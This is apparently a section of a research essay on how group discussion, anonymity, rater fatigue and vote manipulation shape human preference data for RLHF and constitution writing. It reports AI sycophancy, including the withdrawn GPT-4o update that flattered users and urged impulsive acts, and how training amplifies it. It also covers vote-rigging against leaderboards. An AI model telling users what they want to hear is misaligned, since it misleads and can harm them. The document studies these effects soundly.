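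Even a slight convergence within groups can make a poll less precise. Luskin and colleagues describe a typical group whose opinions have a standard deviation of 0.245. If this falls to 0.232, the variance within the group falls by about 10 percent. Suppose each group converges on its own average, and the groups drift apart enough to keep the overall spread the same. The opinions of any two members of a group then have a correlation of about 0.1. With groups of 13, the effective number formula divides the sample by 1 + 12 × 0.1, or 2.2, so 300 participants would count as about 136 independent ones. The loss is smaller if all the groups converge on the same opinion. A developer could show which happened by publishing each group's average alongside the overall result.

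### Opponents in one room

America in One Room tested discussion on subjects where people already had strong loyalties. Its 523 participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy for a weekend, and 844 people formed a control group. The researchers classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized, meaning that at least 15 percent of each party took the strongest possible position, on opposite sides, and most of each party's remaining members who had an opinion leaned toward their own party's side.

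The average Republican and the average Democrat moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues report that support shifted by about 40 percentage points among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed.

This is good evidence that opponents can discuss a divisive question without becoming more hostile to each other's position. It is weaker evidence about groups with no opponents in them, where Sunstein's argument is strongest. A developer's regular raters could easily be such a group, especially if the developer chose them for agreeing with its researchers and then let them settle difficult cases in a chat channel. Random assignment, which protects a deliberative poll, wouldn't help because there would be few dissenters to assign.

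The changes of opinion mostly didn't last. The researchers combined the polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and asked about them again ten months later:

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All five areas | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

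On immigration, participants kept only about 30 percent of their original shift in opinion. When the researchers compared participants with the control group, the long-term effects on policy opinions seemed to disappear.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for public consultation, because the aim is to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh, and people naturally forget them after returning to their usual friends and news sources. But the weekend's opinions might also have faded because they depended on being with the group. A developer could test this by sending participants the briefing again a year later and asking them to answer alone. If forgetting was the cause, many of the changes in opinion should come back.

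This fading means that if a company trains a model on the opinions people held on Sunday afternoon, most of those people might disagree with the model by the following summer. The company could still defend the model by citing the reasons they had given, but it could no longer say that the model reflected what they thought.

### Information, reflection or conversation?

A deliberative poll combines briefing papers, experts, private thought and conversation, and any of these could change people's minds. If reading and thinking caused most of the change, a developer could send each rater a balanced briefing and avoid the risk of group pressure.

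The evidence conflicts on how much discussion itself changes opinions. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier research that separated the parts of the deliberative process and found little or no change among people who received only information. But *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research on citizens' juries in which people changed their views more while gathering information and reflecting than during formal discussion.

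Hewitt and colleagues compared deliberative polls with chatbot conversations. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale in the polls but hardly changed in the conversations (+0.03). Participants could get information and counterarguments from the chatbot, but they never met a political opponent. The missing opponent may not be the reason for the difference, though, because the conversations also lasted about ten minutes instead of a weekend.

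Li and colleagues' own experiment separates private reflection from conversation more cleanly. It had 1,173 American participants, who each read a short neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They rated the policy from 1 to 7 and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities, chosen at random:

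- **Guided reflection:** They talked to an AI that asked what they believed, what they knew or only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers instructed it to stay neutral and not to supply conclusions.
- **Unaided reflection:** They answered much the same questions in writing, alone.
- **No reflection:** They watched an unrelated video.

Everyone rated the policy again, joined an anonymous text chat with two other people, and gave a final rating.

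| Activity | Changed their rating during the activity | Average shift during the activity | Average shift by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided reflection | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Unaided reflection | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |

By the end, opinions in all three groups had changed by about the same amount. People who had reflected with the AI changed their minds earlier and then shifted less during the chat (0.55 points, compared with 0.70 for those who had watched the video). Guided reflection therefore seems to have made some of the change happen sooner without increasing the total.

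About one in six people in the video group changed their rating within minutes, after watching something unrelated to the policy. Some of the changes in the other groups must be the same kind of fluctuation, so a developer shouldn't treat every changed rating as the result of an argument.

The experiment can't show how much the information in the briefing affected ratings, because everyone read it before giving a first rating. It also can't show how people would have rated after only reflecting, because everyone joined a chat. To find out whether raters need to talk to each other, a developer would have to include a group that spent the same total time reading and thinking alone.

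Reflecting with the AI did improve the quality of the conversation. An AI model scored each message for qualities such as giving reasons and treating counterarguments with respect. About 62 percent of the groups that had reflected with the AI scored above the median group in the video condition. Unaided reflection made no detectable difference to these scores and left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. People thinking alone may mostly repeat the arguments for their own side.

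The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. In the 88 groups where everyone was on the same side, discussion quality was lower and guided reflection didn't improve it. This fits the view that discussion works best among people who really disagree. However, one-sided groups were more common for some policies than others, which may explain some of the gap.

Opinions within groups also moved closer together during the chat, even though participants didn't know each other's names. On average, the gap between the two members whose opinions differed most shrank by 0.37 points after the video and 0.56 after guided reflection. Hiding names doesn't stop people from influencing one another, though it may remove the fear of consequences outside the group.

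### Exchanging reasons without names

Some methods let people learn from each other's reasons without meeting. The oldest well-known example is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. The process usually continues for several rounds.

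Anonymity lets a junior expert disagree with a famous one without knowing it, and lets the famous one back down without embarrassment. But someone who sees a summary showing that most of the panel chose 70 percent may still move towards that figure simply because it is popular, as Lorenz's students did. For judgments about AI, a coordinator could send out the reasons on each side and withhold the count until everyone has given a final answer.

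The coordinator has a lot of power in this method, since a careless or biased summary could leave out the best objection. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried giving a similar job to an AI system they call the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts perhaps 32 statements meant to express what the group has in common. A reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the winners to the group. Members rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the best one, and the system uses the criticisms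 to draft new versions. One question takes about 15 minutes.

Unlike the reward model used in ordinary preference-based training, this one predicts each person's preferences separately, so the designer has to choose openly how to combine them. Suppose five people would give one statement scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average, 7.4 against 5.8. A rule that protects the least satisfied person would choose the second, because its lowest score is 5 instead of 1. DeepMind's researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, partly because people could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they felt.

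In the original experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start. Working from the opinions alone, the system weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. After processing the criticisms, it gave minority views more than their proportional weight. Some people will see this extra weight as a fault and others as a reasonable protection.

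However, the system looks for statements that people will endorse, and a vague statement can be easy to endorse. A group that disagrees about romantic chatbots might accept "chatbots should respect their users' wellbeing", but a developer couldn't use that to decide whether to allow them. One way to check is to ask people who weren't involved to apply the final statement to ten difficult cases. If they disagree about most of the cases, the group has agreed on little more than the wording.

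Tessler and colleagues also point out that people can't easily see how a language model reaches its output, so it's harder to trust that it has treated their views fairly. The problem is worse if a company uses its own model to summarise what the public wants from that model. An independent mediator could reduce this conflict of interest, and so could publishing the original opinions without names, although people might still be identifiable from their writing.

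### Simulated citizens

Bringing hundreds of people together for a weekend is expensive, so a developer might want to simulate the participants with language models. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models could do this.

The researchers first gave models the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. The main model's answers differed from real Koreans' answers by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. The simulated answers were also too uniform and no better than chance at showing which groups supported a policy more.

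When the simulated citizens debated in groups of six, they gave reasons, replied to each other and often changed sides, but most of this apparent persuasion didn't depend on hearing anyone else. The researchers also ran a version in which each citizen could see only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, these groups ended up with almost the same balance of opinion as the groups whose members could see each other's contributions.

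The hardest test used a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens based on the age, sex, province, occupation and party of people who answered the poll's first survey. Among real participants who took a side, 57.0 percent initially wanted to resume construction. That share rose to 59.3 percent after they studied the issue and was 59.2 percent after three days of deliberation.

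Before the debates, between 29 and 89 percent of the simulated citizens supported resuming construction, depending on the model. Afterwards, support was between 31 and 49 percent, and all six models produced a majority for stopping construction. A developer relying on any of them would have reported the opposite of what the public decided. The models gave the real outcome correctly when the researchers asked for it directly, so a lack of information about the result doesn't explain the failure.

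The researchers also showed the simulated citizens an argument against their position and varied who had supposedly made it. The simulated citizens were less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed the argument to another participant than when they gave no source. Far more of them, between 81 and 93 percent, changed sides when the researchers labelled it as something the simulated citizen had said earlier.

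The simulated debates lacked the real event's expert presentations and moderators, and richer profiles of the simulated citizens might have helped. Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to collect arguments rather than to predict opinions, though they haven't tested whether the arguments represent what real people would say. A developer could use the debates to draft a briefing, then ask people from the groups concerned what is missing. If the topic were romantic chatbots, for instance, a lonely widower might raise a point missing from the simulated debates.

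## What follows for training on preferences

An influence on raters matters to users only if it changes the finished model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to stop speaking to a brother who has joined an extremist party. Answer A sets out considerations on both sides, and answer B gives blunt advice. In private, 60 percent of raters choose A, but when their colleagues can see the choice, 75 percent do. A reward model fitted to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula learns a score gap in A's favor of 0.41 from the private ratings and 1.10 from the public ones.

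### From a score gap to the model's answers

The last stage of training can magnify that difference. Each answer earns its score from the reward model, minus the penalty, set by β, for drifting away from the starting model. As long as A is worth more than B after this penalty, training keeps making A more likely. It stops when the two are worth the same, which happens when:

new odds of A = starting odds of A × exp((rA − rB) / β)

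This is a two-answer version of a formula that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study ideal training. Suppose the model initially gives A and B equally often, and β is 0.5. Dividing the gap by 0.5 doubles it, which squares the raters' odds. The private odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, become 2.25, so A makes up 69 percent of the model's answers. The public odds of 3 become 9, and A makes up 90 percent.

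| What raters do | Share choosing A | Score gap | A's share of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer privately | 60% | 0.41 | 69% |
| Answer in front of colleagues | 75% | 1.10 | 90% |
| All pay attention to a clearer question | 80% | 1.39 | 94% |
| Same question, but 30% flip coins | 71% | 0.90 | 86% |

With β at 1, the model would give A exactly as often as raters chose it. With β at 0.2, A would make up 88 percent of answers after private rating and more than 99 percent after public rating. If a developer trains hard against its reward model, moderate pressure on raters can therefore lead to almost uniform answers. Hard training also exaggerates honest majorities. When β is 0.5, blunt advice makes up only 31 percent of answers even after private rating, although 40 percent of raters wanted it.

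### Carelessness and shared pressure

Random answers only shrink a majority. In the table, 30 percent of raters choose by coin flip, which cuts an 80 percent majority to 71 percent (0.7 × 80 + 15). A developer who learns the share of guessers from attention tests can recover the original 80 percent by subtracting the 15 points and dividing by 0.7.

Recovering private opinions from public ratings in this way requires collecting some private ratings too. More public ratings only make the wrong figure look more precise. With 100 public ratings, the 75 percent figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. With 10,000, the margin is below 1 point, but the figure is still 15 points too high. When opinion is closely divided, the same pressure changes which option wins. If 45 percent prefer A in private and 60 percent choose it in public, training on the public ratings instead of the private ones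 raises A's share of the model's answers from 40 to 69 percent.

Real carelessness may not be random, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency was systematic and biased in one direction. Working conditions could also push raters in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes this as a hypothesis, without new data. Its central point is that raters' errors can remain after averaging even if raters don't influence one another. Suppose 60 percent of raters choose a candid answer when rested, but only 40 percent do after hours of reading distressing material. If a third of ratings come from tired people, the candid answer wins about 53 percent of comparisons, and hiring more people for the same shifts wouldn't change that.

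Tired raters are hard to tell apart from raters who hold different views. A lasting alias attached to each rating would help, because the developer could compare the same person's choices early and late in a shift. Neither hiding nor publishing raters' names would fix this problem.

What raters believe about the model can change their choices too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people about an AI system's capabilities shifted both their beliefs and their preferences. A rater who thinks a chatbot is bad at medicine might prefer it to send every patient to a doctor, while another with the same values who thinks it is good at medicine might prefer that it give a diagnosis. A developer should ask raters what they think the model can do before treating such a disagreement as moral.

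### What LMArena voters reward

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Nobody pays them or asks them to defend their votes, so the site is a useful place to look for the effects of unaccountable rating.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared its votes with six other preference datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, then trained software to find 32 recurring differences between paired answers in each dataset. An AI model described these differences in words. The researchers then estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

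| Dataset | Feature of the answer | How often it occurs | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | 16% | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | 9% | −14 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | 9% | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | 20% | −14 |
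| PRISM | Gives a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | 23% | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | 10% | +7 |

LMArena voters disfavored refusals more than anything else, while Anthropic's crowdworkers disfavored answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, they found that one answer had correctly refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe content. In other cases, a vote against a refusal can be a sensible complaint about an overcautious model.

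A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9 percent of test cases, when guessing would have scored 25 percent. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest. The new reward model scored 46.2 percent on safety, with no detectable loss on other skills such as maths and following instructions.

We can't tell from comparing LMArena voters with Anthropic's crowdworkers whether anonymity explains their different preferences. The public didn't know the crowdworkers' names either. Unlike the voters, the crowdworkers had an employer who read their work, but they were also paid, given instructions and shown different prompts. Many people visit LMArena to test models, and someone who types a forbidden request to see what happens will be disappointed by a refusal.

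People in ordinary research studies dislike refusals as well. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants who had signed up for a user study reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to answers that partly complied. How the chatbot responded accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found the answer, while the user's intent accounted for almost none. Requiring LMArena's voters to give their names might therefore reduce their taste for toxic answers without making them like refusals.

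Whether a developer can justify reversing 1,000 votes also depends on what the votes were for. If voters only supply evidence about what people enjoy, the developer can note that many enjoy unsafe answers and decide not to provide them. But if the developer has told voters that they decide how the model behaves, reversing their votes breaks that promise.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model noticeably sycophantic. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. The updated model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

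According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It suspects that user ratings amplified the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it hasn't isolated their effect.

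Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new model on a small number of users, and the results suggested that people liked it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' results over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished rolling out the update on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

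The testers' warning is mild evidence for accountable judgment. They were identifiable to their colleagues, had studied the company's rules for the model, and could explain what bothered them. But they hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. They also knew much more about models than most users, so their expertise may have mattered more than their accountability.

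Greater privacy wouldn't have helped, because the users' ratings were probably sincere. A man who enjoys hearing that his resignation letter is brilliant has no reason to hide that when he rates the answer. His rating shows whether he likes the answer now, which is a poor guide to whether he will be glad of it after he has resigned. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. One way to do this would be to ask users again a week later, still in private, whether the advice had helped.

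### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how a slight preference for agreement can grow during training. Suppose a user believes something false, and the starting model agrees with it in 20 percent of its answers. Raters prefer agreement to correction by 60 to 40. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.25, which raises the share of agreeing answers to 36 percent. If the starting model agreed only 1 percent of the time, the share would rise to just over 2 percent. Bias in ratings therefore does the most damage on questions where the model was already unsure.

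Knowing which kind of answer usually wins isn't always enough to predict the result of training. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are polite and beat a correction by 55 to 45. The tenth is outrageous, such as telling a diabetic to stop taking insulin, and loses by 99 to 1. The outrageous answer pulls the average score of agreeing answers below the score of a correction, so very light training makes agreement slightly rarer. With β at 0.5, however, outrageous answers almost disappear, but polite ones become common enough to increase agreement overall. If half of the model's answers agreed before training, about 57 percent do afterwards. A safety test that looks only for outrageous answers would show an improvement even though agreement had become more common.

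To test how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they kept the highest-scoring of several answers to these prompts, sycophancy rose with the number of answers generated. On the other prompts, the same procedure reduced sycophancy. Training on preferences can therefore make a model more honest if the ratings favour honest answers.

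Shapira and colleagues also suggest that ratings may be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers. A user who believes a myth will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, while a stranger may not share the belief. The researchers haven't tested this, but if true, it would affect thumbs-up buttons, LMArena and PRISM, where people rate answers to their own prompts. Someone else could rate the answers instead, but they would have to read the user's conversation, and might not know enough about, say, the user's marriage to tell good advice from bad.

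The paper's proposed remedy is to subtract points from answers that agree with a false belief, using the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the simple case where every agreeing answer scores 0.41 more than every correction, the penalty is 0.41. The developer needs software to recognise agreement, which is hard when an answer endorses a belief only by omission. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false. That is possible for a trivia question, but few people would trust a company to apply the same penalty to users' beliefs about abortion.

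### Manipulated votes

Some people may vote dishonestly to promote a company's model or a political view. Most published work on this concerns LMArena's rankings, not training data. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how researchers warned the site's team in August 2024 that outsiders could often work out which model had written an answer. The two groups then estimated together how many hostile votes would move a model up or down the rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested ways to filter out suspicious votes, which reduced the manipulation but didn't eliminate it.

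Manipulating a reward model on a narrow subject could be easier than manipulating a whole leaderboard, because only a few hundred comparisons may deal with that subject. A rater who supplies 10 percent of the comparisons on an evenly divided question, as each of WebGPT's busiest contractors did overall, can give one side a 55 percent majority. With β at 0.5, about 60 percent of the model's answers then favor that side. If the developer limited each person to 1 percent of the comparisons, that share would be 51 percent.

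Such a limit works only if one person can't open ten accounts. Lasting aliases help if they are hard to replace, and they let a developer remove all of a saboteur's ratings after discovering a few bad ones. An identity check makes extra accounts harder to open, but it creates a list of names that hackers or governments might obtain. An independent company could check identities, give each person a single alias and keep the names from the developer. None of this would stop a campaign group from recruiting 500 real people to follow its instructions.

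A filter that removes unusual votes can also remove the votes of honest minorities. If 30 members of a small religious community all reject the same answer, their votes may look coordinated even though they have never spoken to each other. It would be safer to look for signs unrelated to opinion, such as accounts created in the same hour or choices made too quickly for the voter to have read the answers.

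### When raters discuss their labels

Few experiments have tested how discussion affects the ratings used in AI training. The closest ones are about judgments of offensive language. Developers use these judgments to train filters and safety systems.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) tested having a few people discuss difficult cases while many others rate alone. Workers on MTurk rated the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, or the similarity of the words in 50 pairs, by marking the range of scores they found acceptable. A separate group of 40 workers discussed the items by text chat with one or two partners. Each discussion had to produce a guideline for future raters, such as "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic." The researchers added five of these guidelines to the toxicity instructions and six to the word instructions, then had new people rate the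 items alone.

Disagreement fell on the 10% of items that had originally caused the most. Across all items, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because items chosen for an extreme result tend to look less extreme the second time. But a third group, which received extra context instead of guidelines, showed no significant fall in disagreement on the same items, so this effect probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. However, the most disputed items numbered only five out of 50 in each task. The workers had also written the guidelines while discussing the same comments and words, so the study doesn't show how well the guidelines would work on new cases.

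On the disputed word pairs, raters with guidelines marked wider ranges. The researchers suspect the guidelines alerted these raters to meanings they hadn't considered. If so, discussion turned a disagreement between confident people into shared uncertainty. A choice between two answers can't record that change, so raters who have heard a discussion should be able to mark both answers as acceptable.

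Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, followed six people as they labelled social media posts for prejudice against autistic people. They worked alone, discussed the posts they disagreed about, and revised the labels between rounds. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they rose from −0.3 in the first round to 0.2 in the second and a moderate level later. Because the labels kept changing, it's unclear how much of the rise came from discussion and how much from simpler questions.

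The discussions did reveal why people had disagreed. Some annotators looked for slurs, others tried to work out whether the writer was autistic, and others considered the harm a post might do. The annotators also found posts that nobody could judge without more context. A developer could use these findings to write better instructions, even if it trained only on private ratings.

Working as a group in the final session also made annotators less confident about calling a post "not ableist" (not prejudiced against disabled people), and they tended to choose "unrelated" instead. They may have feared looking insensitive, or learned from one another about harms they had missed. Having everyone relabel the posts in private would help distinguish these explanations. If the annotators returned to "not ableist", fear would be the more likely one.

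No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to rate AI answers in private, under their names or after discussion, and then compared the models trained on their choices. Such an experiment wouldn't have to be very large to detect the kind of pressure in the opening example. Researchers would need about 150 people in each group to distinguish 60 percent from 75 percent on a single question. They would need about 1,500 per group to detect a difference of 5 points, and more where people discuss the question, because they influence one another's answers.

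### Keeping disagreement in the data

Ratings can also lose information after people submit them. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of AI answers to prompts about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Raters gave different scores to the same answer in about 85 percent of cases. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity roughly 53 percent more than models trained on the majority's verdict.

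This is a reason to be careful with group verdicts, which discard disagreement in much the same way. But each answer had about three ratings, which a majority verdict reduces to one, so the advantage of keeping every rating may come partly from having more training data. The researchers also used an AI model to score toxicity, although its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time.

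Results also depended on who gave the ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's, for example, improved results by 3.4 percentage points. A rule requiring public names could therefore change the finished model if it drove away more women than men, even if everyone who stayed rated as before.

### What 6,000 hours can buy

Suppose a developer can pay 1,000 people for six hours each. At one minute per comparison, it gets 360,000 private comparisons. If people instead spend ten minutes hearing the arguments on each question before they judge it, it gets 36,000 considered judgments. The table compares these two options with two mixtures of them.

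| Use of 6,000 hours | Judgments | What they could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Private comparisons, one minute each | 360,000 | 36,000 prompts, ten raters each |
| Private comparisons, with a five-minute explanation of one in ten | 240,000 | 24,000 prompts, ten raters each |
| Discussion, ten minutes per question | 36,000 | 36 questions, 1,000 people each |
| 5,000 hours of private comparisons and 1,000 of discussion | 300,000 and 6,000 | 30,000 prompts with ten raters each, and 60 questions with 100 people each |

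At $15 an hour, each option costs $90,000 in wages. Discussion also needs moderators, balanced briefings and people who are free at the same time. One minute is fast for a comparison. At two minutes each, the developer would get only 180,000 comparisons.

In *Judgment Sieve*, workers received 50 cents for each toxicity rating, plus up to $2 for training and finishing the task. Those who joined discussions were paid $20 for about an hour, which covered ten discussions and ten ratings. With four people assigned to each set of ten items, discussion cost $8 an item, the same as 16 toxicity ratings at 50 cents each.

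The 360,000 comparisons tell the developer less about general tendencies, such as whether people prefer frank answers, than the same number of independent comparisons would. Each person supplies 360 of them, and one person's choices resemble each other. If the correlation between those choices is 0.2, the effective number formula divides the total by 1 + 359 × 0.2, which leaves the equivalent of about 4,900 independent comparisons. Hiring 10,000 people for 36 minutes each would give the equivalent of 45,000 independent comparisons. Training and checking so many people would cost more, but the developer would learn from the experiences and opinions of ten times as many people.

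Private comparisons are the better choice when a model has to learn about thousands of ordinary requests, because no panel could discuss every recipe, cover letter and holiday plan. Discussion makes sense for a small number of questions that affect many answers, such as when to refuse or whether to tell users that they are wrong.

### Combining private ratings with discussion

For the large set, raters could work in private under lasting aliases. An outside company would hold their names, and the developer would see only the aliases. The developer could look for random clicking, compare each person's ratings over time and limit any one person's influence. It shouldn't score raters against prepared answers to moral questions, because that would give them a reason to hide their views again.

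The developer could then take a small random sample of the same prompts to a representative panel, which would discuss them and vote in private. Suppose the private raters chose the franker answer 60 percent of the time across all 30,000 prompts. On the 60 prompts in the sample, those raters chose it 62 percent of the time and the panel 70 percent. Adding the 8-point difference to the overall 60 percent gives an estimate that a panel would have chosen the franker answer 68 percent of the time across the full set.

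That estimate comes from only 60 prompts, so if the difference between panel and raters typically varies by 20 points from one prompt to another, the correction has a margin of error of about 5 points. The correction also applies only to the average. If the panel became franker about medicine but more cautious about religion, adding 8 points everywhere would make the answers about religion worse. For the estimate to apply to all prompts, the 60 have to be a random sample. If a developer sent the panel only the most disputed cases, the results would apply only to similar cases.

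A difference between the panel and the raters doesn't prove the panel is right. Its members may have learned something important, or they may have followed a persuasive speaker. To help tell which, the developer could give the panel's briefing to a fresh group of private raters. If their answers moved in the same direction, information probably caused the change, and the developer would have a good case for correcting the large set. If answers changed only among people who had talked to each other, the developer should look at the reasons they gave and repeat the discussion with another panel before changing anything.

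The method that Movva and colleagues developed suggests a more efficient way to use a panel. It finds 32 features in each dataset, about as many questions as a panel could discuss in six hours. The panel could look at what raters had rewarded and decide which habits the model should learn, instead of judging individual answers. It might accept that people like headings and bullet points, for instance, but object when raters vote against answers that refuse toxic requests. The developer could then reverse or remove those labels. Nobody appears to have tried this with a panel of the public.

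Panel members would need to see real examples as well as the descriptions. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. When Movva and colleagues read the answers, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, and three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A panel that saw only the description might order the developer to correct a prejudice against environmentalism that the raters didn't have.

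## What follows for training on a written constitution

A panel that decides which habits a model should learn is close to writing a constitution for it. A few human judgments then affect a very large number of answers. For example, each of the 16 principles used by Bai and colleagues shaped about 11,400 of their 182,831 AI-generated comparisons about harm.

A written constitution has few enough principles that people can discuss each one. If 100 people discussed each of the 16 principles for 20 minutes, they would need about 530 hours in total. A single rater spending one minute on each of the 182,831 comparisons would take more than 3,000 hours. But a mistake in a principle does more damage than a mistake in a rating, because a badly worded principle biases thousands of labels in the same direction, and producing more labels doesn't help. A careless click spoils only one record, and other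 raters' choices dilute the error.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. This is true of the wording of the principles, but people who agree on the wording may disagree about what a model should say.

### Endorsing a principle, then choosing against it

Suppose 100 people vote on the statement "The AI should always tell users the truth", and 92 agree. They then see a question from a woman whose father has just died of a heart attack. She asks whether he would have lived if she had called an ambulance an hour earlier. Answer A tells her that early treatment often saves lives, so he might have. Answer B tells her that nothing she did could have made any difference. If 65 people choose B, at least 57 of them had agreed that the AI should always tell the truth and then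 chose an answer the model had no grounds to believe.

The two kinds of training would use the same people's views to produce models that favour opposite answers. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.5. After training on the 65 to 35 preference for B, the model would give B about 78 percent of the time. If a feedback model instead applies the principle and favours A with a probability of 90 percent, the trained model would give A about 99 percent of the time.

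Some of the 57 may have agreed with the principle because disagreeing would look bad (social desirability bias). Others may have agreed sincerely without thinking about grief. Neither a vote on the principle alone nor a vote on the two answers can distinguish the two groups.

In a discussion that includes the example, one participant might describe how false comfort felt like a betrayal once she learned the facts. Another might suggest a third answer, that nobody can know what would have happened and that people often fail to recognise a heart attack. The group could then adopt a narrower principle, such as "Don't comfort people with false certainty, but say so when nobody can know." To find out whether they really accept it, the organiser could have them privately rank answers to new questions, such as a patient's question about the odds of surviving cancer.

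Because Anthropic's method draws one principle at random for each comparison, a principle's influence also depends on what else is on the list, and repeating an idea has much the same effect as giving it extra votes. Suppose a list of ten contains one principle about truth, which favours A 90 percent of the time, and three about kindness, which favour B 80 percent of the time. The other six are irrelevant and split evenly. On average, A gets (0.9 + 3 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5)/10, or 45 percent, so the model learns to prefer B even though 92 people endorsed truthfulness.

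### Voting on statements

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to have the public write a constitution. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

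Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

The researchers didn't collect names and identified participants only by a random number, though the survey company that recruited the participants could presumably identify them. Participants didn't talk to each other, although Anthropic has called the process deliberative. They could reject a stranger's statement but couldn't ask what it meant or propose an exception.

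The researchers sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns and chose statements based on a score, the product of the two groups' rates of agreement. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72, just below the final cut-off of 0.723. The larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller one, so if 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one agreed, about 79 percent of all participants would agree, but the statement would score only 0.475.

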